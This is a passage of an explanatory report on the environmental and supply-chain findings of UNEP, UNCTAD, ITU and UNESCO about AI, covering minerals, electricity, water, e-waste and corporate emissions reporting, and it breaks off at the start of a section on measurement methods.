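# What UNEP, UNCTAD, ITU and UNESCO have said about AI's environmental and supply-chain impacts

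## The four bodies and UNESCO's 2021 provisions on the environment

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on chips, servers, data centres, mines and power stations. Building and running them uses metals, electricity and water, and produces greenhouse gases and electronic waste. Since 2021, four United Nations bodies have published on these environmental effects: the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO). None of their documents binds a government, but the documents differ considerably in authority, mostly depending on who had to agree to the wording.

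### Who the four are and what they issued

UNEP, based in Nairobi, is responsible for reviewing the state of the world's environment. Its member states have also asked it to examine how digital technologies could help the environment and how they harm it. Its six-page issue note, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) end-to-end* (2024), is meant to inform governments, companies and the public and to encourage researchers to find objective ways of measuring AI's footprint. UNEP wrote the note in its own name, so the note does not commit any state. Member states take their own positions in the UN Environment Assembly, where they adopted a resolution on AI and environmental sustainability in December 2025, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*.

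UNCTAD works on trade, investment and technology from the standpoint of developing countries. Its contribution is a 2024 flagship report on the digital economy as a whole, which brings together other people's research. The report counts as expert advice.

The ITU coordinates the world's radio frequencies and sets technical standards for telecommunications. It has issued reports on digital companies' emissions and energy use, written with the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies. It has also issued standards for measuring environmental impact. The ITU calls its standards "Recommendations" too. Governments and companies help draft them, and they are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a buyer includes them in a contract.

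UNESCO covers education, science, culture and communication. Its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is the only one of the four bodies' main texts on AI and the environment that states negotiated as a political commitment. Experts from 102 member states worked on the draft in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). The United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, was not a member at the time and attended as an observer. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its members, adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021.

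A UNESCO recommendation is weaker than a treaty. Member states are to apply this one "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or whatever other means suit their constitutions. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) called it "essentially non-binding". When journalists raised this, UNESCO officials replied that member states realised the world needed such an agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, which barely addressed enforcement. But a citizen or a neighbouring country can remind a government that it agreed to the Recommendation, which they can't do with UNEP's note or UNCTAD's report.

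### One server, from mine to scrap

All four bodies write about the "life cycle" of technology, meaning every stage from raw materials to disposal. For a server that trains or runs AI models, the cycle begins when miners dig up copper, gold, tantalum and rare earths, and refiners purify them. A chip factory turns silicon into processors, using a great deal of electricity and very pure water. An assembler builds the processors into a server, and a freight company takes it to a data centre. There it draws power day and night for some years while a cooling system removes the heat, often by evaporating water. Once newer chips do the same work more cheaply, the operator retires the server, and somebody resells it, strips it for metal or dumps it. A life cycle assessment is a standard method of adding up the environmental impacts of all these stages.

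These are the server's direct effects, which are the impacts of making, running and disposing of the equipment itself. Indirect effects arise in the other activities people use the server for. A haulage firm may use it to plan shorter routes and burn less diesel, and an oil company may use it to find another field. Higher-order effects are the wider changes in behaviour that follow. If cheaper haulage leads shoppers to order twice as often, the diesel saving may vanish, and once cars drive themselves people may travel further. Higher-order effects are much harder to measure than the server's electricity use, which a meter can record, because an analyst has to estimate what people would have done without the technology, and that estimate is far more open to dispute.

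Companies divide their greenhouse gas emissions differently, into three Scopes. For the firm that owns the data centre, Scope 1 covers emissions from its own sources, such as backup diesel generators, Scope 2 covers those from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers those of its suppliers and customers, including the mine and the chip factory. The Scopes count only greenhouse gases, so a company can report all three in full without mentioning water.

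### What states agreed in 2021

UNESCO's Recommendation covers the environment in its values, its principles and Policy Area 5, one of its eleven lists of actions for governments.

Under the value "Environment and ecosystem flourishing", everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle "must comply" with applicable international and domestic environmental law, and "should reduce" the system's environmental impact, including its carbon footprint. They should also prevent the unsustainable exploitation of natural resources. The passage uses "must" for laws that already bind these people and "should" for what it adds to those laws.

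The principle of sustainability starts from the observation that AI can help or hinder sustainable development, depending on how countries apply it. It calls for continuous assessment of AI's human, social, cultural, economic and environmental impact in light of evolving goals such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but doesn't assign this task to anyone in particular. Under a separate principle, on proportionality, nothing in the life cycle of an AI system shall go beyond what a legitimate aim requires. Policy Area 5 relies on this second principle.

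Under paragraph 84, the first in Policy Area 5, "Member States and business enterprises" should assess and reduce the direct and indirect environmental impact of AI systems throughout their life cycle. The paragraph lists carbon footprint, energy consumption and the environmental impact of extracting raw materials to manufacture AI technologies. Without the explicit mention of extraction, a reader might have doubted that mining was covered, because the Recommendation elsewhere describes the life cycle of an AI system as running from research and design to disassembly and termination, with no mention of mining or manufacture. The list is explicitly open-ended, but it does not mention water or electronic waste. The paragraph also omits higher-order effects, unless "indirect" covers them. It does not divide the work between governments and companies, so each could leave it to the other, and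 it sets no method, interval or duty to publish.

Under paragraph 85, governments should offer incentives, "when needed and appropriate", for AI that helps the environment, for instance by predicting climate-related problems, detecting pollutants or speeding up access to sustainable energy. The phrase "circular economy" (production in which goods last longer and people repair, reuse and recycle them) appears here as something these applications should support, not as a requirement on servers in general.

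Under paragraph 86, which has the strongest wording, governments should ensure that developers and users of AI favour methods that use data, energy and resources efficiently. They should also require evidence that an application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards can support the case for using it. Where such evidence is lacking, "the precautionary principle must be favoured", which is the only use of "must" in Policy Area 5. Nobody should use AI where it has "disproportionate negative impacts on the environment".

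In environmental law, the precautionary principle usually means that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify failing to prevent it. Paragraph 86 instead applies the principle to uncertainty about whether an AI application works or has adequate safeguards. A system that demonstrably works, but whose water use nobody has measured, does not clearly trigger it, though the earlier passage on values mentions precaution in more general terms. The rule against disproportionate harm has a similar weakness. It shares a sentence with the precautionary principle, and that sentence opens "If this cannot be done". On a strict reading, this condition applies to both halves of the sentence, so the rule covers only AI that lacks the required evidence. The more natural reading is that the rule stands by itself, but a government could use the strict reading to avoid it.

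### A data centre in a dry basin

Even on the generous reading, someone has to apply the rule. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in a river basin with 20 million cubic metres of usable water a year, of which farms and towns already take 18 million. The data centre would evaporate 1 million. That is 5% of the basin's usable water, but half of what is still unclaimed. The Recommendation gives no reason to prefer either figure.

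"Disproportionate" also requires a comparison, and the principle of proportionality suggests comparing the water used with the aim of the AI system. But a large data centre rents capacity to thousands of customers, whose uses range from reading X-rays to generating advertisements and change from year to year. An official deciding on the building permit cannot know these aims, and a customer who knows the aim doesn't know which river the cooling water comes from. The operator might offer to cool with air instead, which would spare the river but typically use more electricity, moving part of the harm to wherever the power station is. UNESCO's text doesn't specify how to weigh litres of water against tonnes of carbon.

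The Recommendation does not assign the decision to anyone. The water authority could refuse the withdrawal, the planning office could refuse the building, a ministry could write a general rule, or the company could decide for itself. Under the Recommendation, public authorities should assess the AI systems they use or plan to use and prohibit any use that would violate the state's human rights obligations, but the text has no matching instruction for environmental damage.

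UNESCO has since published the *Ethical Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire for teams that buy or build AI systems, which goes some way towards measuring environmental harm. The team grades each likely harm to the environment by its gravity, from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic", by who suffers it and for how long, by how far it can be remedied, and by its likelihood. The team then describes the extreme cases that would require stopping the system immediately. The questions cover the hardware's life cycle, from raw material extraction through power consumption to the scrapping of old equipment, and the effects of using the system, such as self-driving cars drawing people away from public transport. None of the life-cycle questions is about the system's own water consumption, though their introduction mentions water. More importantly, UNESCO doesn't define any grade on the scale as "disproportionate",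 and the project's own team does the grading.

India shows what governments use without such a threshold. On 6 August 2026 Sudha Murty, a member of the upper house of parliament, asked whether the environment ministry had assessed AI data centres' heavy freshwater use in water-stressed regions, and whether it would set separate clearance rules for them. The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres* reported that the government indicated it had no such plan. NDTV's *In Parliament, Centre Lists Water Usage, Environmental Norms For Data Centres* reported that, under the existing rules, a data centre needs prior environmental clearance depending on its physical footprint, while any groundwater it pumps falls under guidelines from the water ministry. Paragraph 86 seems to require weighing the water used against the worth of the computing, and neither rule,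 as reported, involves this.

### Whether anyone checks

The Recommendation leaves monitoring to the member states, with help from UNESCO. UNESCO helps mainly through a national questionnaire, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023). An independent consultant or research organisation fills it in, supported by a team from government, universities, business and civil society, to produce a country report with recommendations. UNESCO does not use the questionnaire to rank countries.

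The first question in the questionnaire's environment section is whether the country has, or is developing, a policy on AI's environmental impact. The follow-up questions are whether anyone has assessed how well the policy works, whether it covers land and water, energy and carbon, and the effects of particular uses such as fossil fuel exploration, and whether an environmental impact assessment is ever mandatory before someone uses AI. The questions include water, which paragraph 84 does not mention, but not raw materials, which it does. They also leave out electronic waste, the preference for efficient methods and the rule against disproportionate harm. Because all of the questions concern policies, a country could answer yes to every one without knowing how much electricity its data centres use.

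By late 2025, assessments were under way in more than 70 countries, according to UNESCO (2025). The environmental findings that UNESCO has publicised are limited. In Chile, the assessors found no policies on AI and the environment. UNESCO attributed this to poor coordination between ministries over data, which may be part of the reason but hardly explains why there were none. Chile presented a new national AI policy in May 2024, and UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, praised the country as the first Latin American member state to turn its assessment into concrete action, as Marca Chile (2024) reported.

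India's assessment took eighteen months and drew on more than 600 people. One of its recommendations is to build environmental sustainability into the planning and deployment of AI infrastructure (UNESCO, 2026). UNESCO and India's electronics ministry launched the report in February 2026, and the environment ministry replied to Murty less than six months later. It is unclear how typical either country is, because UNESCO was still synthesizing the completed assessments in late 2025.

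Paragraph 84 was also addressed to companies. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation reviewed public disclosures and survey answers from 2,972 companies. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, 72% reported no impact assessment of AI of any kind, and 11% of those that did report one reported an environmental assessment. That is roughly 90 companies, or 3% of the total. Some of the others may assess their environmental impact without disclosing it, which paragraph 84 allows.

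## Syntheses of published research: UNCTAD's 2024 report and UNEP's 2024 note

Because so few companies report any environmental assessment of AI, UNCTAD and UNEP had to rely mostly on outside estimates, some from peer-reviewed studies and others from campaign groups and consultancies. UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2024* (2024) covers digital technology as a whole, from production through use to waste, while UNEP's much shorter note covers only AI. Several of their best-known numbers have a different meaning in the headlines than in the original studies.

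### Production

In *Digitalization trends and the material footprint*, the report's chapter on mining and manufacture, UNCTAD argues that digital technology has not reduced the world's use of materials. Many people had expected it to do so by moving activities online. A telephone contained 10 chemical elements in 1960 and 27 in 1990, and a smartphone in 2021 contained 63. Manufacturers need many of these elements in very pure form. Miners also have to dig up more rock to get them, because average ore grades for many commodities have halved in four decades.

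The most quoted figure is that making a 2 kg computer takes 800 kg of raw materials. UNCTAD took it from a 2019 study by Justice et Paix, a non-governmental organisation. That ratio of 400 to 1 is above the general range for electronics given in the same passage, which is 50 to 350 times the finished weight. UNCTAD also cites 70 kg for a smartphone, which includes use and disposal, and 32 kg for a two-gram chip, a ratio of 16,000 to 1. UNEP repeats the 800 kg figure when it describes data centres. But a 2 kg computer is a laptop, and nobody can reliably scale the figure up to a rack of AI servers, because the rack contains a different mix of steel, copper and chips.

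UNCTAD's data on where minerals come from are much firmer, because they are based on annual statistics from the US Geological Survey. In 2023 the Democratic Republic of the Congo mined 74% of the world's cobalt, and China mined 77% of the world's natural graphite and 69% of its rare earths. China also refines over half of the cobalt, about 90% of the rare earths and nearly all of the natural graphite, according to figures from 2019 to 2021. Multinational companies do much of the mining, so a country does not necessarily control the mines on its territory.

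UNCTAD also warns that production of graphite, lithium and cobalt could rise by 500% by 2050. In the report's foreword, Rebeca Grynspan, UNCTAD's secretary-general, attributes this to demand for "digital and low-carbon technologies". But the World Bank, which made the projection in 2020, calculated demand only from low-carbon energy technologies, not from laptops or servers. In the chapter itself, UNCTAD also attributes the projected rise to low-carbon energy technologies, and adds that the share of rising mineral demand due to digitalization "is not known".

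For lithium, at least, that share is probably small. Consumer electronics made up 20.5% of battery demand in 2018. According to a study that UNCTAD cites, their share would fall to 2.6% by 2030, while electric vehicles would account for 88.9%. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in its 2025 minerals outlook that lithium demand would grow about fivefold by 2040 under existing policies, again mainly because of batteries. Data centres matter more for some minor metals. The IEA estimated that by 2030 they could need more than a tenth of today's supply of gallium, which is used in chips and power electronics.

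### Use

UNCTAD concludes that production is the most damaging stage of digitalization when minerals, water and emissions are considered together. In its figures for energy and emissions alone, however, 56–80% of the digital sector's life-cycle impact comes from use. The split varies by type of equipment. Manufacturing accounts for about 80% of a smartphone's greenhouse gas emissions, but UNCTAD's *Environmental impacts in the use phase of digitalization* cites an estimate that running data centres in 2020 caused three times the emissions of producing their equipment.

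The headline figure for this stage is that data centres used 460 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2022, about as much as France. The figure comes from the IEA and covers "data centres, cryptocurrencies, and artificial intelligence", as quoted in *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). UNCTAD's chapter mentions cryptocurrencies, but the overview and the website, which far more people will read, leave them out. The chapter's estimate without them is 240–340 TWh, or 1–1.5% of world electricity, which is closer to the United Kingdom or Mexico than to France. Bitcoin mining alone used about 120 TWh in 2023, the same as the difference between 460 TWh and the top of that range.

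The forecast attached to this figure also became firmer. The chapter says consumption "could" pass 1,000 TWh in 2026, again including cryptocurrencies, but UNCTAD's website says the IEA expects it to. The IEA's later report *Energy and AI* (2025) put data centres at about 415 TWh in 2024 and projected about 945 TWh for 2030, both excluding cryptocurrencies. Comparing 415 TWh with the earlier 460 TWh therefore gives the false impression that consumption fell, when it rose quickly.

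Even the better figures are modelled estimates, because hardly any country meters its data centres separately. Some researchers multiply the number of servers sold by the power each one draws. Others add up what companies and governments report and estimate the remainder. Others extrapolate from internet traffic, often assuming that energy use rises in proportion to traffic, which later research refuted. Estimates and projections for 2020 range from about 200 TWh to over 1,000 TWh, and the highest come from extrapolation. The IEA's *Energy and AI* still describes "substantial uncertainty" about present and future consumption.

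The evidence on water is thinner. One study put the water footprint of running US data centres at 513 million cubic metres in 2018. Seven large companies together reported using about 50 million in 2022, across all their sites. Most of the gap arises because the study includes the water that power stations use to generate the data centres' electricity, and the companies' figure does not. About a fifth of the water that US servers use directly comes from river basins under moderate to high water stress. UNCTAD rightly treats the problem as local, since a world total reveals little about the effect on a dry town.

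UNCTAD cites an estimate that training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, evaporated 700,000 litres of fresh water in Microsoft's US data centres. Training it in the company's Asian data centres would have taken three times as much. Operators can sometimes cut carbon emissions by moving training to sunny places and hours, but these also tend to be hot, so cooling takes more water.

### Waste

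Between 2010 and 2022, annual waste from digital equipment grew from 8.1 to 10.5 million tons. Formal systems collected 24% of it worldwide in 2022, with rates of 47% in developed countries and 7.5% in developing ones. Informal collectors handle much of the rest in developing countries, often recovering metals in ways that poison the workers and the soil, and official statistics don't cover most of their work.

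The 10.5 million tons cover screens, monitors and small IT and telecommunications equipment. UNCTAD says the figure excludes batteries, satellites and many internet-connected devices. Judging by the category names, it also excludes full-sized servers. It is therefore a reasonable guide to the volume of discarded phones and laptops, but a poor guide to waste from AI data centres.

### Ecologically unequal exchange

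UNCTAD's main argument is that trade in minerals and digital goods benefits some countries at the expense of others. It calls this "ecologically unequal exchange", a term from research on trade and the environment. In its account, developing countries export minerals with little or no processing. Other countries turn these into digital goods and keep most of the value, while the damage from mining and manufacturing stays where it occurs. The exporters then buy back the finished devices at a much higher price, and later receive rich countries' used equipment. Because they earn little at each stage, they cannot afford to move into better-paid work and continue to export minerals on the same terms.

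Trade statistics show that many developing countries depend on mineral exports. Copper makes up 69% of Zambia's goods exports and 53% of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. But some rich countries are also major mineral producers, and Australia is one of the two largest producers of lithium. China, which UNCTAD classes as developing, mines its own graphite and rare earths, refines them and builds devices that use them.

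UNCTAD illustrates the division of value with a "smile curve", a diagram in which design and marketing, mostly in developed economies, earn more than the physical production between them. The diagram has no numbers. The best evidence on this division is a 2022 study of trade in digital goods by Zhou and colleagues, which UNCTAD cites. They found that emerging regions bore 82% of the carbon emissions, while developed regions received 58% of the value added. This is a real imbalance, though emerging regions still received 42% of the value. The figures are also better evidence about factories than about mines, since Asian countries do most of the manufacturing. The comparison may group together places with little in common, such as a Congolese cobalt town and a Chinese electronics city.

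The claim about environmental damage is well founded for mining in general. Producing a ton of lithium from brine, for instance, takes almost 2 million litres of water, often in places that have little. But nobody can work out how much of the damage is due to digital technology because, as UNCTAD concedes in a footnote, data on the minerals extracted for digital equipment "are not available". UNCTAD's figure for rich countries' dependence on foreign materials, 9.8 tons per person in 2017, covers all materials, including fossil fuels and crops.

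The evidence shows the direction of the trade in waste but not its size. Used equipment typically moves from developed to developing countries, while valuable parts such as circuit boards mostly move the other way. UNCTAD calls the trade in used equipment "largely uncontrolled", which is why it is hard to count. Its other figures suggest that developing countries would have a serious disposal problem even if the imports stopped. Collection rates are 47% in developed countries, 7.5% in developing countries and 24% overall, which implies that developing countries generate nearly 60% of the waste themselves.

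The claim that poor countries are locked into this cycle is the hardest to establish because it is about causes. UNCTAD itself gives a counterexample. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore to attract refineries and battery makers, and the strategy "appears to be successful", despite a challenge at the World Trade Organization. China's rise from raw materials to finished electronics also suggests that countries can escape the cycle. UNCTAD would answer that both countries needed deliberate policy, which it recommends, and that smaller countries have less bargaining power. That seems right, but it means that countries are locked in to different degrees. UNCTAD has shown that gains and burdens are unevenly distributed, but not how much of the unevenness comes from digital goods, let alone from AI.

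### UNEP's note on AI

UNEP's *AI has an environmental problem* (2024) summarises the note UNEP published in September 2024 and a longer foresight report. It lists direct impacts that UNCTAD also covers: mining for chips and servers, electricity use, water for construction and cooling, and electronic waste containing hazardous substances such as lead and mercury. UNEP is more distinctive on the effects of using AI, though its example of self-driving cars replacing public transport also appears in UNESCO's questionnaire.

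UNEP does not use consistent terms for these wider effects. The summary treats the self-driving cars as an unintended consequence of an application and climate misinformation as a "higher-order" effect, but in an interview with UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, UNEP listed misinformation among AI's "indirect" impacts. UNEP gives no estimate of any of these effects and considers them impossible to predict. They could still be larger than all the direct effects it lists. UNCTAD gives one measured example of the mechanism, from mobile networks. Between 2015 and 2020, the energy needed to send each unit of data fell sharply, but traffic grew seventeenfold and the networks' total energy use rose by about 25%.

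UNEP's main theme is the lack of data. Golestan Radwan, its chief digital officer, said "there is still much we don't know". When UNEP released the note, it added that researchers had done too little research on the impacts, especially in the global south. In a later submission to a UN review of digital policy, UNEP blamed a "fragmented patchwork" of standards, which leads people to measure the same thing in conflicting ways.

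The summary handles its numbers loosely. According to UNEP, the number of data centres has risen from 500,000 in 2012 to 8 million. UNCTAD counted about 5,500 co-location centres (which rent space to other firms) in January 2024 and 926 very large "hyperscale" centres in mid-2023. UNEP's figure presumably includes even very small sites, such as office server rooms.

UNEP also writes that AI infrastructure may soon "consume" six times more water than Denmark. The estimate goes back to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), by Pengfei Li and colleagues, which compared withdrawals. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, an aquifer or the mains, including water that is later returned, such as a power station's cooling water. Consumption is the part that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* projected that AI would account for withdrawals of 4.2–6.6 billion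 cubic metres in 2027, four to six times Denmark's, and for consumption of 0.38–0.60 billion. UNEP presented the top of the withdrawal range as consumption, which makes its figure about eleven times too high.

UNEP repeats the well-known comparison that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search. It credits the IEA, which gave figures of 2.9 watt-hours (Wh) for a request and 0.3 Wh for a search. Those figures date from fourteen years apart. The 2.9 Wh came from a 2023 estimate of how many servers ChatGPT needed, and the 0.3 Wh came from a 2009 Google blog post.

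The ratio between the energy used by a chatbot query and by a search no longer holds for ordinary text. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, and two months later Google gave 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. Both figures are the companies' own, and neither covers training. A current ratio is impossible to calculate because Google has not updated its figure for a search, and many searches now include an AI-written answer. Early estimates of the energy used by video streaming, which newspapers repeated widely, also needed large corrections, as some were up to 140 times too high.

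An average text query is also becoming less representative of how people use AI. According to DigiWorld's *UN University calls for urgent, multi-stakeholder action*, one high-resolution AI video clip can take more than 415 Wh, over 1,200 times Altman's figure for an average query.

### AI's own share

UNCTAD measured digitalization as a whole and warns that existing studies "do not adequately capture" recent developments in AI. Its one estimate of AI's share of world electricity use is less than 0.2% in 2021. That estimate combines the energy use of digital technology with AI's share of data-centre work and traffic, but its sources for that share date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. UNCTAD adds that nobody has settled what counts as AI in such a calculation. Search engines, for instance, used machine learning long before they generated answers.

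The UN University, a UN research organisation separate from the four bodies, published a better estimate on 3 June 2026. Miriam Aczel and colleagues at its Institute for Water, Environment and Health found that AI used roughly 20% of data centres' electricity in 2025 and expected 40% by 2030, according to The Independent's *UN issues stark warning over environmental impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). A fifth of the IEA's 415 TWh for 2024 would be 83 TWh, or about 0.3% of the world's electricity, and the true figure for 2025 is probably somewhat higher. AI's share is therefore small worldwide but growing fast, and it is much larger where data centres cluster. In Ireland, data centres of all kinds used 18% of the country's electricity in 2022.

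Digital Watch's article on the UN University report, *UN warns of AI's growing environmental footprint*, put electricity use by "data centres supporting AI applications" at up to 945 TWh in 2030, but that is the IEA's projection for all data centres. If AI accounts for 40% of it, AI would use about 380 TWh. The article's water and land figures, which are the household water needs of 1.3 billion people and more than 14,500 square kilometres, are probably based on the same 945 TWh. If so, AI's 40% share would be nearer the needs of 520 million people and 5,800 square kilometres.

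As Schonhardt (2026) explains in *AI's environmental impacts not fully understood, UN says*, these are footprints of generating the electricity, so they are not comparable with the cooling water that companies report. The UN University uses them to make the point that low-carbon electricity can have other environmental impacts, which UNCTAD and UNEP only touch on. Bioenergy needs on average more than 30 times as much water as coal and 100 times as much land. A company that switched its data centres from coal to bioenergy might therefore report lower emissions while using far more water and land.

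The report also fills part of the gap on waste. According to The Maritime Executive, AI infrastructure could produce up to 2.5 million tons of electronic waste a year by 2030. That would equal nearly a quarter of UNCTAD's total for 2022, but most of it would be additional to that total because UNCTAD's figure seems to leave out servers.

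## Company disclosures and technical measurement: ITU's reports and standards, and UNESCO's model tests

UNCTAD and UNEP relied mainly on other people's estimates. The ITU has instead added up the figures companies publish about themselves and written standards for measuring the impact of an individual AI system.

### Two hundred companies

The ITU and the World Benchmarking Alliance have published *Greening Digital Companies* every year since 2022. The fifth edition appeared in August 2026 but uses data for 2024, so it misses most of the recent growth of AI. According to IT-Online, the companies reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions equivalent to 301 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 1.2% more than a year earlier and about 0.8% of the world's energy-related emissions. The 163 companies that disclosed their electricity use consumed 494 TWh, and ten of them accounted for 54% of that total.

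Most of the companies, 151, had near-term targets for Scope 1 and 2 emissions, of which 114 had passed a check against science-based criteria and 85 were on track. Only 25 companies reported buying 100% renewable electricity. The fifth edition is also the first to review transition plans, in which companies set out how they will reach their climate goals, and the reviewers found 81 of these comprehensive. The data come from public disclosures, as the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Greening Digital Companies 2026* (2026) explains, so the review cannot show whether companies will carry out their plans.

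The 200 are the digital companies on the Alliance's list of the 2,000 companies it considers most influential. ITU and World Benchmarking Alliance's *Greening Digital Companies 2025* (2025) covers 75 telecoms operators, 59 electronics makers and 66 software and IT services companies, and this last group includes online retailers and ride-hailing firms. The 166 companies that reported both Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions earned 94% of the group's revenue, so the others probably add little to total emissions. A greater weakness is that only 50 companies had submitted their figures for outside verification.

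The sample also changes. The first edition covered 150 companies, and 14 of the 200 were replaced between the 2024 and 2025 editions. For example, Activision Blizzard was dropped because Microsoft had bought it, and the chip-maker STMicroelectronics was added. The compilers do not revise earlier years when companies merge or republish their figures. These changes matter because the latest rise, from 297 to 301 million tonnes, is only about as much as two average companies in the sample emit.

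The last two editions compare as follows.

| | 2023 data (2025 edition) | 2024 data (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions, million tonnes | 297 | 301 |
| Electricity use, TWh | 581 (164 companies) | 494 (163 companies) |
| Companies reporting Scope 1 | 87% | 89% |
| Companies reporting all relevant Scope 3 categories | 53% | 47% |
| Scope 3 share of emissions, among companies disclosing it | 84% | 76% |
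| Companies reporting 100% renewable electricity | 23 | 25 |

The 15% fall in the electricity figures in one year is more likely to reflect a change in the sample, or in how one or two very large companies report, than a real trend, because emissions rose and the largest companies were building data centres. The drop in Scope 3 reporting is also odd, since the 2026 edition was publicised as showing improved climate reporting. The criteria may have become stricter, but only Scope 1 reporting clearly improved in the published figures.

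Even if the small rise in emissions is partly an artefact, the companies are far from making the cuts set out in a 2020 ITU standard. The standard sets a path for the ICT sector (the makers and operators of digital devices, networks and data centres) to cut emissions by 45% between 2020 and 2030, or nearly 6% a year.

### Two ways to count the same electricity

Most of these companies' operational emissions are Scope 2, which companies can count in two ways. Suppose a company uses 10 TWh of electricity a year, on a grid that emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Location-based accounting multiplies these figures and gives 4 million tonnes. If the company has also bought certificates for 9 TWh of wind power, market-based accounting treats that 9 TWh as emission-free and counts only the remaining 1 TWh, which gives 0.4 million tonnes (assuming the remainder has the grid's average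 emissions).

The next year, the company's electricity use grows to 12 TWh and it buys certificates for 11.5 TWh. It could truthfully announce either that its location-based emissions rose by 20%, to 4.8 million tonnes, or that its market-based emissions halved, to 0.2 million.

Location-based accounting gives a company almost no credit for signing a long-term contract with a new wind farm, even though the contract may be the reason the wind farm exists. Market-based accounting treats that contract the same as a certificate from a decades-old dam, which may change nothing except the company's accounts. The location-based figure is the better guide to how much strain data centres put on power systems.

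The headline emissions total in the 2025 edition of *Greening Digital Companies* must be mainly location-based, although according to the method note, the figures are market-based unless a company reported only location-based ones. Companies reported 46 million tonnes of Scope 1 emissions, 244 million of location-based Scope 2 and 79 million of market-based Scope 2. Scope 1 and location-based Scope 2 add up to 290 million, close to the published 297 million, whereas Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 add up to only 125 million. The 2026 total is only 1.2% higher, so it must also be mainly location-based.

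Elsewhere, the 2025 edition uses market-based figures where possible. For example, it uses them to calculate Scope 3's share, which raises that share to 84%. Its breakdown by subsector adds both versions of Scope 2 together, which counts some electricity twice and puts telecoms at 280 million tonnes instead of 260 million.

The gap between the methods is widening among the companies that matter most for AI. Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data, says in *Data-Center Power Has Quadrupled* (2026) that firms dependent on data centres reported Scope 2 emissions 76% below their grid-based level, compared with 41% below in 2021. The renewable share of power also differs widely by region, at 18.5% for companies in East Asia and the Pacific and 68% for those in North America, according to Eco-Business' *Chinese and US tech firms drive bulk of digital power use*. Some of this difference may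 be due to poor reporting, because the 2025 edition counted companies that did not publish a renewable share as having none.

### Chips and mines in Scope 3

A cloud company reports the emissions from chip-making and mining mostly under two Scope 3 categories, "capital goods" and "purchased goods and services". The companies in the 2025 edition reported 60 million tonnes under capital goods and 252 million under purchased goods and services. The largest category, at 612 million tonnes, was the use of products they had sold, which includes the electricity that customers' phones and laptops consume.

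These figures show that a company's own sites are usually a small part of its footprint. They show little about chips or mines in particular, because "purchased goods" also includes office furniture and consultancy, and companies don't divide purchases between the two categories consistently. Both categories should include mining, since they cover everything up to the supplier's factory gate, but nobody can separate mining from the rest.

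Many companies also calculate these emissions from what they spend. In the simplest version, they multiply the money paid to suppliers by an average emission factor for the supplier's industry. If a chip shortage doubles the price of a processor, its calculated emissions double too, even if the emissions from making it haven't changed. A company that pays extra for a cleaner chip would appear to have higher emissions.

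Adding up companies' Scope 3 emissions also leads to double counting. Emissions from the electricity a chip factory uses are Scope 2 for the chip-maker, but Scope 3 for both the firm that assembles the server and the cloud company that buys it. The sample contains companies at each of these stages, so its Scope 3 total of more than a billion tonnes counts many emissions several times. The total is useful for comparing the stages of a company's supply chain but not for estimating the sector's footprint, which ITU puts at between 1.5% and 4% of global emissions.

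### Did AI cause the rise?

The ITU has become more confident about AI's role in the tech sector's growing footprint. *Industry growth and rising energy demand put pressure on tech sector sustainability* (2024) attributed this growth to demand for hardware, network services, data storage and "emerging technologies". *Tech sector emissions, energy use grow with rise of AI* (2025) described rising emissions as "fueled by" advances in AI and data infrastructure, though the 2025 edition itself calls AI only "one probable driver" of electricity demand.

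The best evidence comes from comparing groups of companies. The Guardian Nigeria's *Digital companies emit 301m tonnes of carbon as AI drives energy surge* reports that the operational emissions of four major AI and cloud providers reached "up to 239 per cent of their 2020 levels" in 2024, while 14 large telecoms operators cut theirs by 11%. The difference points to a cause specific to the cloud companies, and AI is the obvious candidate.

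AI isn't the only reason for the rise in emissions, though. The companies do not report AI's electricity use separately, and ordinary cloud computing also grew quickly after 2020. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so nearly half the period predates the generative AI boom. Amazon, the second-largest emitter in the 2025 edition, runs warehouses and delivery vans as well as data centres. The evidence that AI is driving emissions is much weaker for the sample as a whole. Three of the five largest emitters are Chinese telecoms operators, and the ITU and the Alliance noted that the 1.4% rise in 2023 was close to the growth in global emissions generally. The disclosures therefore support the claim that AI is a major reason for rising emissions at a few cloud companies, but they cannot be used to calculate its share or to show that it explains the sector's total.

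These percentages are also easy to misquote. In his foreword to ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025), Tomas Lamanauskas, the agency's deputy secretary-general, wrote that the emissions of four AI-focused companies had increased "by 150 per cent on average" between 2020 and 2023. In the edition he cited, they had risen *to* 150% of their 2020 level, an increase of 50%. The newer figure of 239% does not show how much faster emissions are now growing, because the words "up to" suggest that it is the highest of the four companies' figures, not their average.

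### What researchers fail to measure

*Measuring what matters* reviews about thirty studies, tools and standards to find out how people calculate the footprint of an AI model. The working group that wrote it, which included members from banks, technology firms, non-profits and the ITU, found that most of the calculations depend on assumptions.

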